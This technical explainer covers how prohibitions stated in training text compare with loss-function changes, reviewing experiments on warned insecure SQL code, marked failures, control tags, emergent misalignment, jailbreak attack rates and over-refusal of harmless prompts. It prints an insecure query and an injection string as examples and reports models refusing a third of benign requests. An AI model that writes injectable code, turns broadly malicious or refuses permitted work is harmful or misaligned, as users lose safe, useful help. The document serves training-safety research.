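# Stating prohibitions in training text versus encoding them in the loss function

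## How a prohibition enters a language model's training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a document or conversation, it assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next. It writes by repeatedly picking a piece based on those probabilities. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it on smaller, chosen sets of examples to turn it into an assistant that answers questions or writes code.

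Either stage can leave the model with a habit the developer does not want, called the *target behavior*. One response is to add a *written prohibition* to the training data, meaning ordinary language that says the behavior is bad or that the model must not do it. Another is to change the loss function, the formula that training minimizes, so that the behavior itself raises the loss. The two can have opposite effects on the model because of the arithmetic of a single training step, even though they can look like the same instruction to a human reader.

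### A coding model with a bad habit

Take a coding assistant that builds database queries by pasting in whatever a user typed. The insecure line and its safe replacement look almost alike:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name)   # insecure
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))    # safe
```

If a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` as a name, the insecure line sends the database a condition that is always true, and the database returns every user. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, calls this flaw SQL injection and defines it as building a command from outside input without neutralizing the characters that could change the command's meaning. The entry recommends parameterized queries, like the safe line above, where `?` marks the value's place and the database treats the value only as data.

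Public text about code contains both insecure examples and their secure replacements, sometimes on the same page. An older edition of the Python documentation's *sqlite3* chapter shows an insecure query under the comment "Never do this -- insecure!" and a parameterized one just below it. Mor (2016), in *sqlite documentation bug*, complained that someone glancing at the page could copy the insecure query, and asked the maintainers to show only the secure one. Mor was thinking of human readers, who can go back and read the comment.

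### What one training step does

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's *logit*. The *softmax* function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The probabilities always sum to one, so a token can gain only if others lose.

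The standard objective is the *next-token loss*, also known as cross-entropy. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write it as a sum over every token of every training text. For one text it is:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Each term is zero when the model gives the actual next token a probability of one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A *gradient step* computes how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) applies the same procedure to an existing model, using a chosen set of examples, usually requests paired with good answers.

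The step pushes the logits by $x^* - p$, where $x^*$ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token, and $p$ is each token's current probability. The logit of the token in the text goes up by one minus that token's probability, and every other token's logit goes down by its own probability.

The two database lines are identical up to `name = `, where one continues with `'%s'` and the other with `?`. Suppose only three continuations exist, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and apply one step of size 1 directly to the logits. (Real training changes the weights behind the logits, and in far smaller steps.)

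| Next token | Before training | After a step on the insecure line | After a step on the safe line |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'%s'` | 67% | 77% | 36% |
| `?` | 24% | 16% | 55% |
| anything else | 9% | 7% | 9% |

This calculation is the same whether or not the text approves of the code. If "Never do this" appears above the insecure line, the step still raises the probability of `'%s'`. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, points out that standard training has no signal that specifically penalizes content the text warns against. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, makes the same point by sorting training methods by whether an example can have a negative learning rate, which it cannot in SFT. Answers outside the training set lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

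The warning becomes part of the context, so the step raises the probability of `'%s'` *given preceding text that includes the warning*. A model could in principle learn to write insecure code only after a warning and safe code everywhere else. Whether it does is an empirical question, but there is some reason to expect insecure code to become likelier without a warning too, since the same weights produce the predictions in both settings. Ren fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on question-and-answer data and tracked the probability of mismatched pairs, where the answer to one training question follows a different question. That probability kept rising throughout training, although the pairs made no sense. These are small models, and the data contained no warnings, so the result establishes only that text learned in one context can become likelier in another.

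Training on good examples alone has a milder version of this problem. In the same experiments, learning a preferred answer at first made a range of similar answers more likely, largely regardless of their quality, and made them less likely only later. The database example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the model starts a query line in 10% of its answers, and training on safe code raises that to 30% while cutting the share of those lines that use `'%s'` from 67% to 36%. The share of answers with an insecure query then rises from about 7% to about 11%, because the model writes more queries. A developer would therefore see an increase when counting insecure lines per answer, but a decrease when counting them per query.

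### Where a prohibition can go

Several options keep the next-token loss and change only the text. The developer can wrap the insecure line in a warning, as the Python documentation did, or write a rule ("always pass user values as parameters") with no insecure code anywhere near it. The developer can also train on a refusal, in which a request for a pasted-together query is followed by an answer that declines. An *inoculation prompt* openly asks for the insecure version during training. The developer removes the prompt when the model goes into use, hoping that the model has tied the habit of writing insecure code to that instruction. A related method uses *control tags*. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a special token for "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence or line of code, then asked for the good kind when generating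 text.

The remaining options that use a loss change how much each token counts, or in which direction. It helps to add a weight $w_t$ to the formula:

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Plain training sets every weight to 1. *Loss masking* sets some weights to 0, so that the model reads those tokens as context but is not trained to produce them. This is routine in SFT. For example, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) computed the loss only on the assistant's responses and masked the user's messages. The effect of masking depends on which tokens the developer masks. If only the warning is masked, the model is still trained to write insecure code after a warning. Masking the insecure code removes the direct training to write it.

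Weights between 0 and 1 make a bad example count for less. Korbak and colleagues tested a version that multiplies each segment's loss term by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is a score for how acceptable the segment is and $\beta$ sets how strongly the score affects the weight. Because an exponential is always positive, even a very low score can shrink a segment's effect on training toward zero but cannot reverse it.

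Reversal requires a different term in the loss. An *unlikelihood loss* penalizes the model for giving probability to chosen tokens, such as `'%s'` at the point where the safe and insecure lines diverge. *Preference optimization*, whose best-known form is DPO, trains on pairs and raises the probability of the safe line relative to the insecure one. A developer can also act on the network's internal activations instead of the token probabilities, for example by adding or subtracting a *steering vector*, a direction that strengthens or weakens a trait.

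| Where the prohibition goes | Are the bad tokens present? | Direct push on their probability |
|---|---|---|
| Warning around the insecure code | Yes | Up, after a warning |
| Rule with no insecure code | No | None |
| Refusal | Not in the answer | None, though the refusal displaces them |
| Training prompt that asks for insecure code | Yes | Up, after that prompt |
| Control tag | Yes | Up, after the "bad" tag |
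| Mask on the insecure code | Yes, as context only | None |
| Lower weight | Yes | Up, but less |
| Unlikelihood penalty | Yes | Down |
| Preferred alternative | Yes, as the rejected answer | Down, relative to the safe answer |
| Change to activations | Depends on the method | None from the change itself |

The last column covers only the direct push at the positions where the bad tokens appear or would appear. Because all contexts share the same weights, a method with no direct push can still make the behavior more or less likely, and an upward push under a tag or prompt may or may not carry over to ordinary use.

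### Reading a prohibition is different from training on one

Chatbots often comply with a prompt that says "do not use string formatting in SQL", but the same sentence affects a model through a different mechanism when it is training data. In a prompt, the prohibition is part of the input the model uses to compute its answer. The weights stay fixed, and the effect ends when the sentence leaves the context. In training, the prohibition is part of the text the model learns to predict. The sentence is no longer present when the model is used, so it affects the answer only through the changes that gradient steps made to the weights.

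Showing a model insecure code in a prompt seems to do little harm. The security survey *SoK* (2025) gave six models either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 functions covering 75 types of weakness. The models reproduced flaws 1.0 to 5.5% more often after seeing the vulnerable version, but the increase was not statistically significant. Patched examples did not help. Each prompt contained only one example and no training was involved, so the result does not show that putting the same functions into a fine-tuning set would be safe.

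Direct comparisons of the two routes mostly concern facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, always with the name first, and asked it to supply the name from the description. The model was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt, but scored near zero after fine-tuning on the same sentences. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, and it closed when the researchers had a model write out the inferences in advance and added them to the training text. Fine-tuning can therefore convey an implication, but often only if the training text states it.

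Training on a label such as "this is false" has a similar problem. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on documents containing made-up claims, with strongly worded notices before and after each document saying that its contents were fiction. The trained models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Yet when the prompt stated the document's status, the same base model flagged the fiction well enough for Penman to use its answers as training targets. Penman tentatively suggests that part of the cause may be how short the notices are compared with the documents. This is plausible because the loss sums over tokens, so a short notice contributes relatively few terms. The experiment covers only one model of moderate size, and believing a claim is not the same as adopting a behavior. Still, it shows that a model can understand a label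 in a prompt and fail to learn it from training.

### Two questions to ask of every method

One question is whether the target behavior becomes less common, meaning that the assistant writes fewer insecure queries in ordinary use than it did before. The other is whether the model learns something new about the behavior. It could learn a technique, become willing to use it on request, or change its conduct more widely.

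The wider change is called *emergent misalignment*, which is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Domingues and colleagues' definition requires that the behavior increase on prompts outside the training domain, that its content also lie outside that domain, and that the increase not be a mere loss of capability.

A model that writes more injectable queries after training on injectable queries therefore does not qualify as emergently misaligned. But insecure code is one of the kinds of data known to cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure answers to Python requests, then gave it 44 prompts on topics such as needing money quickly or ruling the world. Some of its answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.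 Fine-tuning on correct code did not have this effect. So a developer who adds insecure code to a training set, even to forbid it, has to check more than the model's database queries.

The two questions can have different answers for the same method. A model might no longer write insecure queries unprompted, yet produce better attacks when a user asks for them. Answering the second question requires comparing the trained model with the model before training, and preferably also with a control model. Domingues and colleagues built such controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets by training on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones.

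Knowledge of a prohibited behavior can also be useful. Korbak and colleagues kept bad text in their training data so that the model could learn from it without imitating it, and an assistant that reviews other people's code has to recognize an injectable query. Including an example in a prohibition is riskiest when the model has not already learned the behavior. Most coding models have already seen examples of SQL injection in pretraining, so one more adds little knowledge, though it can still make the model more likely to write injectable queries. For an obscure exploit, the example in the prohibition may be the first in the model's training data.

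## Training on bad examples marked with warnings

In December 2025, Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on insecure code under labels such as "DO NOT USE" to test whether the model would still produce such code in ordinary use. It put vulnerable code in 76.7% of its answers, up from 16.7% before fine-tuning.

Other researchers have produced better models by training on clearly marked failures. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in where the experiments put the mark and whether it was still present during testing.

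### What the warning experiment measured

Enkhbayar compared five training sets. One presented vulnerable code as the correct implementation. Another surrounded vulnerable code with warnings and explained what to avoid. A third used only prose to describe flaws such as SQL injection, and a fourth mentioned such flaws only in passing, for example in fiction about hackers or news about breaches. The control set had extra secure code and no mention of vulnerabilities. Enkhbayar mixed clean code into every set to imitate realistic data, in which the material of interest is a small share, and then asked the models to write code for tasks such as database queries, file operations and logins.

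| Training data | Answers with vulnerable code | 95% interval, assuming 30 answers | Answers with the warning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 7–34% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 66–93% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code under warnings | 76.7% | 59–88% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws | 33.3% | 19–51% | 12% |
| Indirect references | 23.3% | 12–41% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 3–26% | 0% |

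(The intervals are not in the paper. The reasoning behind them comes below.)

The measure treats an insecure query under a "DO NOT USE" comment the same as one with no comment. That seems right for a user who asked for working code, since the user may copy the line and skip the comment. Mor made this complaint about the Python documentation.

### Two routes to the bad code

The last column of the table shows that every answer from the warning-trained model contained the warning. The model had learned to respond to an ordinary request with the whole pattern, including the warning.

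Call the warning $W$. For a given request, the chance of bad code splits into a route through the warning and a route without it:

$$p(\text{bad}) = p(W)\,p(\text{bad}\mid W) + \big(1-p(W)\big)\,p(\text{bad}\mid \text{no } W)$$

A training example that consists of a warning followed by insecure code adds two terms to the next-token loss (treating the insecure code as a single continuation):

$$-\log p(W) - \log p(\text{bad}\mid W)$$

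Training therefore increases both factors of the first route. The loss does not include the chance of bad code *without* a warning, so that chance changes only through spillover between contexts that share the same weights. The numbers below, invented except for the 77%, show how much each part affects the result.

| Case | $p(W)$ | $p(\text{bad}\mid W)$ | $p(\text{bad}\mid \text{no } W)$ | $p(\text{bad})$ |
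|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| Model always writes the warning | 100% | 77% | any value | 77% |
| Model writes it one time in ten | 10% | 77% | 16% | 22% |
| Model never writes it, no spillover | 0% | 77% | 16% | 16% |
| Model never writes it, some spillover | 0% | 77% | 40% | 40% |

Enkhbayar's model is in the second row. Its 76.7% is an estimate of $p(\text{bad}\mid W)$. The model never skipped the warning, so the experiment provides no information about the other route and can't rule out that the model would be safer than before when it skips the warning.

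A warning rate of 100% is also strange if code with warnings was a small share of the training data. A model that matches its training data should write the warning about as often as it appeared with similar requests in training. Perhaps nearly all the database and login examples came with a warning. Or perhaps the model always picked the most likely next token, which can turn a modest majority in the training data into 100% of the output. Either way, a developer whose data contain a few examples with warnings among many clean ones on the same topic should probably expect something closer to the third row.

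Loss masking can separate the routes. If the developer masks the warning but not the code, the $-\log p(W)$ term disappears from the loss, and training no longer directly teaches the model to write warnings. Ordinary requests then take the second route, and the result depends on spillover.

### How much 30 answers can establish

The paper does not give the number of answers behind each rate, but the six rates correspond to 5, 25, 23, 10, 7 and 3 out of 30, which suggests 30 answers per condition. With 60 answers per condition, all six counts would have to be even, which has a probability of about 1 in 64. The fit is imperfect because the 12% in the last column is not a multiple of 1/30.

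The main result is that the warning-trained model's rate was 60 points above the untrained model's. Assuming a sample size of 30, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly 36 to 75 points, well above zero.

The comparison with direct exposure is much weaker. Enkhbayar correctly calls the two rates statistically indistinguishable, but this does not support the claim elsewhere in the paper that they are equivalent. The data are compatible with a warning lowering the rate of vulnerable code by 27 points or raising it by 14. An experiment would need around 560 answers per condition to distinguish 77% from 83% reliably (80% power at the 5% significance threshold).

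The small differences near the baseline may be noise. If prose descriptions had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 5 and 10 out of 30 would appear about 23% of the time. The results for indirect references and extra secure code are even closer to the baseline. So the experiment is poor evidence either that describing SQL injection teaches it or that secure examples reduce it. But it is decent evidence that prose is much less harmful than warned code, since 10 out of 30 is far below 23.

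These intervals also account only for randomness in sampling answers. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and a second run on the same data could give different results.

### The feature analysis and the attempted repairs

Enkhbayar argues that warnings fail because the model represents describing a flaw and committing it in the same way. The evidence comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that expresses a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable kind of text. A feature associated with code execution reached a strength of 150 to 180 when the model generated vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and stayed below 20 for safe code. Enkhbayar also trained a linear classifier on activations from vulnerable code without warnings, and it flagged all the code with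 warnings too.

This overlap is weaker support than it looks, because the model was writing vulnerable code in both conditions, and a feature that responds to vulnerable code should be active in both. A model that never wrote such code unprompted would presumably show the same overlap if made to produce a warned example. Testing the hypothesis would require text that discusses the flaw without containing it. The analysis also used a different model, Gemma-2-2B, so it cannot show what fine-tuning changed inside Llama.

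The attempts to undo the habit are harder to interpret, because the reported numbers do not fit together:

- Enkhbayar tried 15 system prompts and concludes that prompting "uniformly" fails. Yet a prompt saying that the model's training might be compromised brought the rate to 0%.
- A prompt saying that security does not matter raised the rate from 7% to 20%. The starting point of 7% is nowhere near the 76.7% that the prompts were supposed to fix.
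- Setting a few features to zero while the model wrote its answers left the rate at 88%, which is higher than the original 76.7%. The text lists four features for this test, while the caption of the matching figure names a different one.
- Holding features at zero during further fine-tuning (a form of concept ablation, which a later section covers) reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability.

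The last result is encouraging, but without a consistent starting rate, it is hard to know how much the method achieved. None of this affects the main finding, which is based only on the behavioral counts.

### When the developer chooses the route

*Negative-aware training* puts the mark in the request, and the developer includes the good mark whenever the model is used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) used this method in *NAT* to train agents, which are models that solve a task over several steps by calling tools such as a calculator. They had GPT-3.5 attempt math problems and kept both the successes and the failures. They added a sentence to the request for each success, asking for a solution that "correctly" answers the question, and used "incorrectly" instead for each failure. They computed the loss only on the text the agent generates, then tested the model with the "correctly" version.

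In terms of the two routes, the added sentence sets the chance of the bad mark to zero at test time. The model never has to decide whether to write a mark, and the remaining risk is spillover from the failures into the good context. Because Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the same failures without marks, their results give some idea of how large the spillover is. The figures are for LLaMA-2-7B with 2,000 successes and, in the last two rows, 10,000 failures:

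| Training data | Math problems solved | Faulty tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 35.6% | 3.6% |
| Successes and failures, unmarked | 44.4% | 10.5% |
| Successes and failures, marked | 46.9% | 7.9% |

Training on failed attempts helped the model solve problems. But most of the gain (8.8 of 11.3 points) appeared even when the failures weren't marked, so it came mainly from having more worked attempts to learn from. Failed attempts at a math problem usually contain many sensible steps.

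Faulty tool calls are closer to a behavior that a developer would want to suppress, and the failures contained many of them. Marking the failures removed a bit over a third of the increase in faulty calls that they caused. Even with the good mark in place, the model made more than twice as many faulty calls as the model trained on successes alone. Training on successes alone was therefore the best of the three methods for suppression.

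Poor examples also lowered the model's accuracy even when they were marked. When Wang and colleagues added marked failures from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to the successes, average accuracy over four math tests fell from 55.9% to 52.7% with 2,000 successes, and from 64.2% to 58.0% with 5,000. Marked failures from GPT-3.5 raised accuracy to 64.6% and 67.4%, respectively.

The wording of the marks made almost no difference. Average accuracy was 63.6% with "correct" and "incorrect", 64.0% with two random strings, and 63.3% with the labels swapped, so that successes were marked "incorrect". The model apparently used the marks only to tell two groups of text apart, which is also how control tags work. This suggests that a sterner written warning won't help much, at least in models of this size.

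*Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method called *mistake tuning*, which puts the label "correct rationale" or "incorrect rationale" between each question and its worked solution. Two Flan-T5 models fine-tuned this way were compared with models trained on correct solutions only. Accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K rose from 14.3% to 18.4% for the model with 780 million parameters, but only from 23.8% to 24.3% for the one with 3 billion. Gains on two other math benchmarks ranged from about 3 to 6 points. No model was trained on the same solutions without labels, so most of the gains may have come from the extra data. The loss formula also includes the label tokens, which trains the model to write "incorrect rationale" itself, as in the setup that caused trouble with warned code.

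A mistake can also be followed by its correction, so that the next-token loss raises the probability of the correct text as well. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on synthetic math problems in which some wrong steps were immediately followed by their corrections. These models reasoned more accurately than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free data. *Can LLMs Learn From Mistakes?* (2024) reports gains from fine-tuning on mistakes that GPT-4 had identified and corrected. Chen et al. (2024), in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, exposed models to harmful mistakes along with an analysis of what was wrong, and found that the models' answers became safer.

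A correction helps in math because only the final answer counts. A coding assistant that writes a query vulnerable to injection and then fixes it has still shown the user the vulnerable one. Corrections seem better suited to code review, where the insecure line is in the user's message and the developer can mask it in the loss.

Newer results from training on plain failures are less favorable. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, fine-tuned three models on wrong solutions after the models had already been through reinforcement learning on math. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning did not reliably improve them.

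### Whether models learn to discount labeled text

A warning might work better if the model had already learned in training that text with that label is unreliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a small effect of this kind. They gave famous people random aliases and trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on statements identifying the person behind each alias. Each statement began with one of two random tags, one for statements that agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data and the other for statements that did not.

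The researchers then trained the model on new statements under both tags, without question-and-answer pairs. The model absorbed less from statements under the tag that had been unreliable before. This effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. But even in the first stage, where the data contradicted the unreliable statements, the model absorbed them to some extent.

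The bad tag differs from a typical warning because other training data showed that statements under the tag were useless for predicting anything else. The words "DO NOT USE" above a code sample come with no such evidence, and the code under one warning is a good guide to the code under the next. A developer could try to supply the evidence, for example by including many requests answered with secure code, but it's unclear how far an effect on small facts would carry over to coding habits.

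As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the warning experiment on a much larger model. The closest test used false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per false claim, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to instill a false belief. In another, the notice also listed which parts were false.

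The notices weakened the models' belief in absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. When Slocum and colleagues asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the notice and identified the documents as false. Penman found much the same with an 8-billion-parameter model, so the failure to learn from the notice does not appear to be limited to small models. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, or to nobody, also had no strong effect.

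Source labels do matter when a model reads them in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models given conflicting claims prefer the one from the more credible source, although repeating a claim can reverse the preference.

### Removing the mark, supplying it, or quoting the code

One of the labels that Slocum and colleagues tried still worked after they removed it. They trained on chats instead of documents, with a system prompt that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the prompt, the model did not believe the facts. They suggest that the training mostly changed how the model plays a role. The size of the gradient steps supports this explanation, because a model that has been told to pretend is already likely to give the false answer and so has less to learn. A notice that merely calls a document false contains no such instruction. The same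 instruction worked less well above documents than in chats, so the format seems to matter too.

Slocum and colleagues put a short tag with no instruction at the start of each training document, masked it, and added ordinary web text. Their models brought up the false fact less often in unrelated conversations, but believed it about as firmly when a question called for it. Nobody has measured this for code, but if insecure code behaves like a false fact, masking the warning would stop the model from producing code like the marked examples unprompted, though it might still write an injectable query when someone asks for a database lookup.

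Adding the good mark to prompts when the model is in use is more reliable than just leaving out the bad mark, because the model was trained to associate the good mark with good answers. However, the developer must add it to every request, and any user who finds the bad mark can still use it to get bad answers. Using random strings as marks only makes them harder to guess. This matters little if the bad answers are faulty calculator calls, but a lot if they are working exploits.

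Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters after a tool call had failed. Including the failed call in the prompt made the models more likely to repeat it, raising its share of the probability among a fixed set of candidates from 0.06 to 0.54. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect. The study involved no training, and a vulnerable function in the prompt had little effect on the larger models in the *SoK* survey. Still, for a small model, a reminder to "pass user values as parameters" is probably safer than one that quotes the insecure line to forbid it.

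## Replacing bad text with rules, refusals and explanations

A developer can keep the lesson of a bad example and leave out the example. An article can explain that pasting a visitor's input into a database query lets the visitor change what the query does, without printing the insecure line. In Enkhbayar's experiment, training on such prose led to far less vulnerable code than training on insecure code with warnings.

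Most other evidence comes from larger experiments that change the pretraining data and then measure whether the model complies with harmful requests. In these experiments, replacing bad text worked better than deleting it. Which part of the replacement caused the improvement is less clear, and one of the more successful methods keeps the bad text in the loss.

### How to rewrite a bad document

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5 and used the score to decide how to treat each one. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3, keeping their facts and adding context about why the subject is sensitive. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The rewriting instructions also required each sentence to be safe when read alone, which is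 sensible for next-token training because a model can learn a sentence without learning the disclaimer a paragraph earlier.

Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines, briefly explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. In the database example, the alternative would be the parameterized query. Maini and colleagues then had a model turn these refusal dialogues into articles, which they call *moral education* data, so that the lesson would also appear outside conversations.

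In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model add short comments to web pages, written in the first person as the assistant. They gave the model a *constitution*, here a list of 35 articles on matters such as honesty and harm. In a comment on an insecure query, the assistant might explain why it would pass the name as a parameter. They then trained a new model on both the unaltered page and the comment, so this method states the prohibition without removing the forbidden text.

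### Which ingredients lowered compliance

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. They fine-tuned each model on chat examples that included refusals, then fine-tuned it again on the school math problems of GSM8K. After the chat stage, every model had an *attack success rate* (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) close to zero. The math problems contained nothing harmful, but training on them undid part of the refusal behavior, and much more of it in some models than in others:

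| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% | |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus tags on harmful text | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Maini and colleagues describe moral education as the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by less than any other addition. This doesn't show that it was the weakest ingredient, because it was added after the rewritten documents and refusals had already removed some of the problem, and it repeated the refusals' material in another format. Measuring each ingredient's effect would require adding it alone to the same base data, preferably with several pretraining runs per version. The refusals also contained explanations, so we can't tell from these numbers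 whether reasons work better than rules.

Deleting the harmful documents left the model more compliant than keeping them. The paper's explanation is that a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible for refusals, which depend on recognizing a harmful request. It seems less relevant to the database example, because a model can write a parameterized query without having seen an injectable one.

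The last row adds a special tag, scattered across 5% of the token positions in harmful documents (rates of 3% and 10% worked less well). The model learns to predict the tag as ordinary text, and Maini and colleagues used that prediction while generating answers. At each step, their decoding method keeps several candidate continuations, computes the probability that the tag would come next after each one, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. Enkhbayar's model also learned to predict its warning, and this led it to write vulnerable code. Here the developer can use the same kind of prediction to avoid bad text, but only if they control how the model generates its answers.

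The attack success rate was about 30% when tags were added only during chat fine-tuning, and about 8% when they were added in pretraining. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of early tagging. The model with late tags had "standard pretraining", which suggests unmodified web text, while the model with early tags was also trained on the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education. Compared with models without tags, late tagging lowered the rate by about 9 points, from 38.8%, and early tagging lowered it by about 12 points, from 20.0%. Early tagging still looks proportionally more effective, but most of the gap between 8% and 30% could come from the other data.

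A model can also reach a low attack success rate by refusing too much. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but a later test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics found none. Minder and colleagues tested the released model on two other sets of harmless prompts, and it refused 33.2% of them. When they applied their own chat fine-tuning to the same pretrained model, refusals fell to 17.3%, but the attack success rate rose. Much of the over-refusal, and some of the apparent safety, therefore came from the original chat fine-tuning.

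### When to introduce the replacements

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data and model size to test whether replacements need to be included from the start of pretraining. They pretrained on 600 billion tokens and introduced the replacements after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, using only safe documents until then. They trained a fourth model only on safe documents throughout.

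With ordinary sampling, models with a start 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both right after pretraining and after chat fine-tuning. After further training on math, the best start was around 20%. With tag-based decoding, introducing everything at the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had more time to associate the tag with harmful text. But when Sam and colleagues attacked the models with strings of text optimized to make them comply, the models with a start at 20% or 60% held up better under tag-based decoding.

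The model that started latest saw less than half as much replacement data as the one that started earliest, so the experiment varies quantity as well as timing. Sam and colleagues reasonably argue that timing matters too, because safety did not simply rise with quantity. But the error bars for attack success reflect repeated sampling of answers, not differences between pretraining runs, which could also produce an uneven pattern. The results are better evidence that a short delay is harmless than that 20% is the right number.

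Using replacements from the beginning did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2%, compared with 36.1% with safe documents only. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy was 12.7% with replacements and 6.0% with safe documents only. Rewriting probably preserved facts that filtering discarded.

### Adding the assistant's comments to the bad text

Minder and colleagues commented on about 10% of their pretraining documents: everything that a classifier scored 3 or higher for harm, plus a similar amount of benign text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training data. For a document $d$ with a comment $r$ inserted after token $k$, the loss is:

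$$L = -w\sum_t \log p(d_t \mid d_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_s \log p(r_s \mid d_{\le k},\, r_{<s})$$

The standard method sets $w$ to 1, so the model learns to predict harmful documents as usual. A special token before each comment marks the change of speaker, and the model is not trained to predict that token. Minder and colleagues also prevented the model from using the comment as context when predicting the rest of the document. The model therefore learns what people write on the web from the documents, and learns from the comments what the assistant would say about those documents.

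After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned every model on chat answers written under the same constitution. Among models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, the one with comments throughout pretraining chose the option that followed the constitution in 66.7% of test scenarios, compared with 55.2% for the one without them. It also chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often in a set of moral dilemmas that the training did not target. Both tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, so they don't measure how it acts when it writes freely.

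Another model got the same comments only at the end of pretraining. It did worse than the model with early comments, by 19 points on the dilemmas and 14 points on the harder constitution questions, but it resisted *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) at least as well. A developer who mainly wants more reliable refusals can therefore add the comments late. For models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, starting early helped much less on the dilemmas, by about 4 points. Minder and colleagues see this as a sign that the benefit grows with scale. They may be right, but they compare two scales that differ in both model size and data, and the confidence intervals do not cover differences between training runs.

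Most of the effect appeared only after the matching chat training. Directly after pretraining, the gap between early comments and no comments was about 3 points on both tests. For the model with both early and late comments, the attack success rate was 12% with the matching chat answers and 39% when Minder and colleagues used the original answers to the same prompts. Using the same special token in pretraining and in chat mattered little by comparison. So the chat answers have to be similar to the comments in values and style, and marking where the assistant speaks isn't enough.

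The ablations, which Minder and colleagues ran only at the smaller scale, are the most relevant part for a developer who wants to avoid training on bad text:

| Change to the standard method | Choosing what the constitution requires | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| No loss on harmful documents ($w=0$) | Close to no comments at all | Slightly better than no comments |
| Comments in the third person | Close to no comments at all | Slightly better than no comments |
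| Summaries instead of comments | Close to no comments at all | Slightly better than no comments |
| Reasons for refusing instead of comments | Worse than standard | Worse than standard |
| Comments on harmful documents only | Worse than standard | Worse than standard |
| Comments on benign documents only | Worse than standard | Worse than standard |
| Comments at the end of each document | Clearly worse than standard | Marginally worse than standard |

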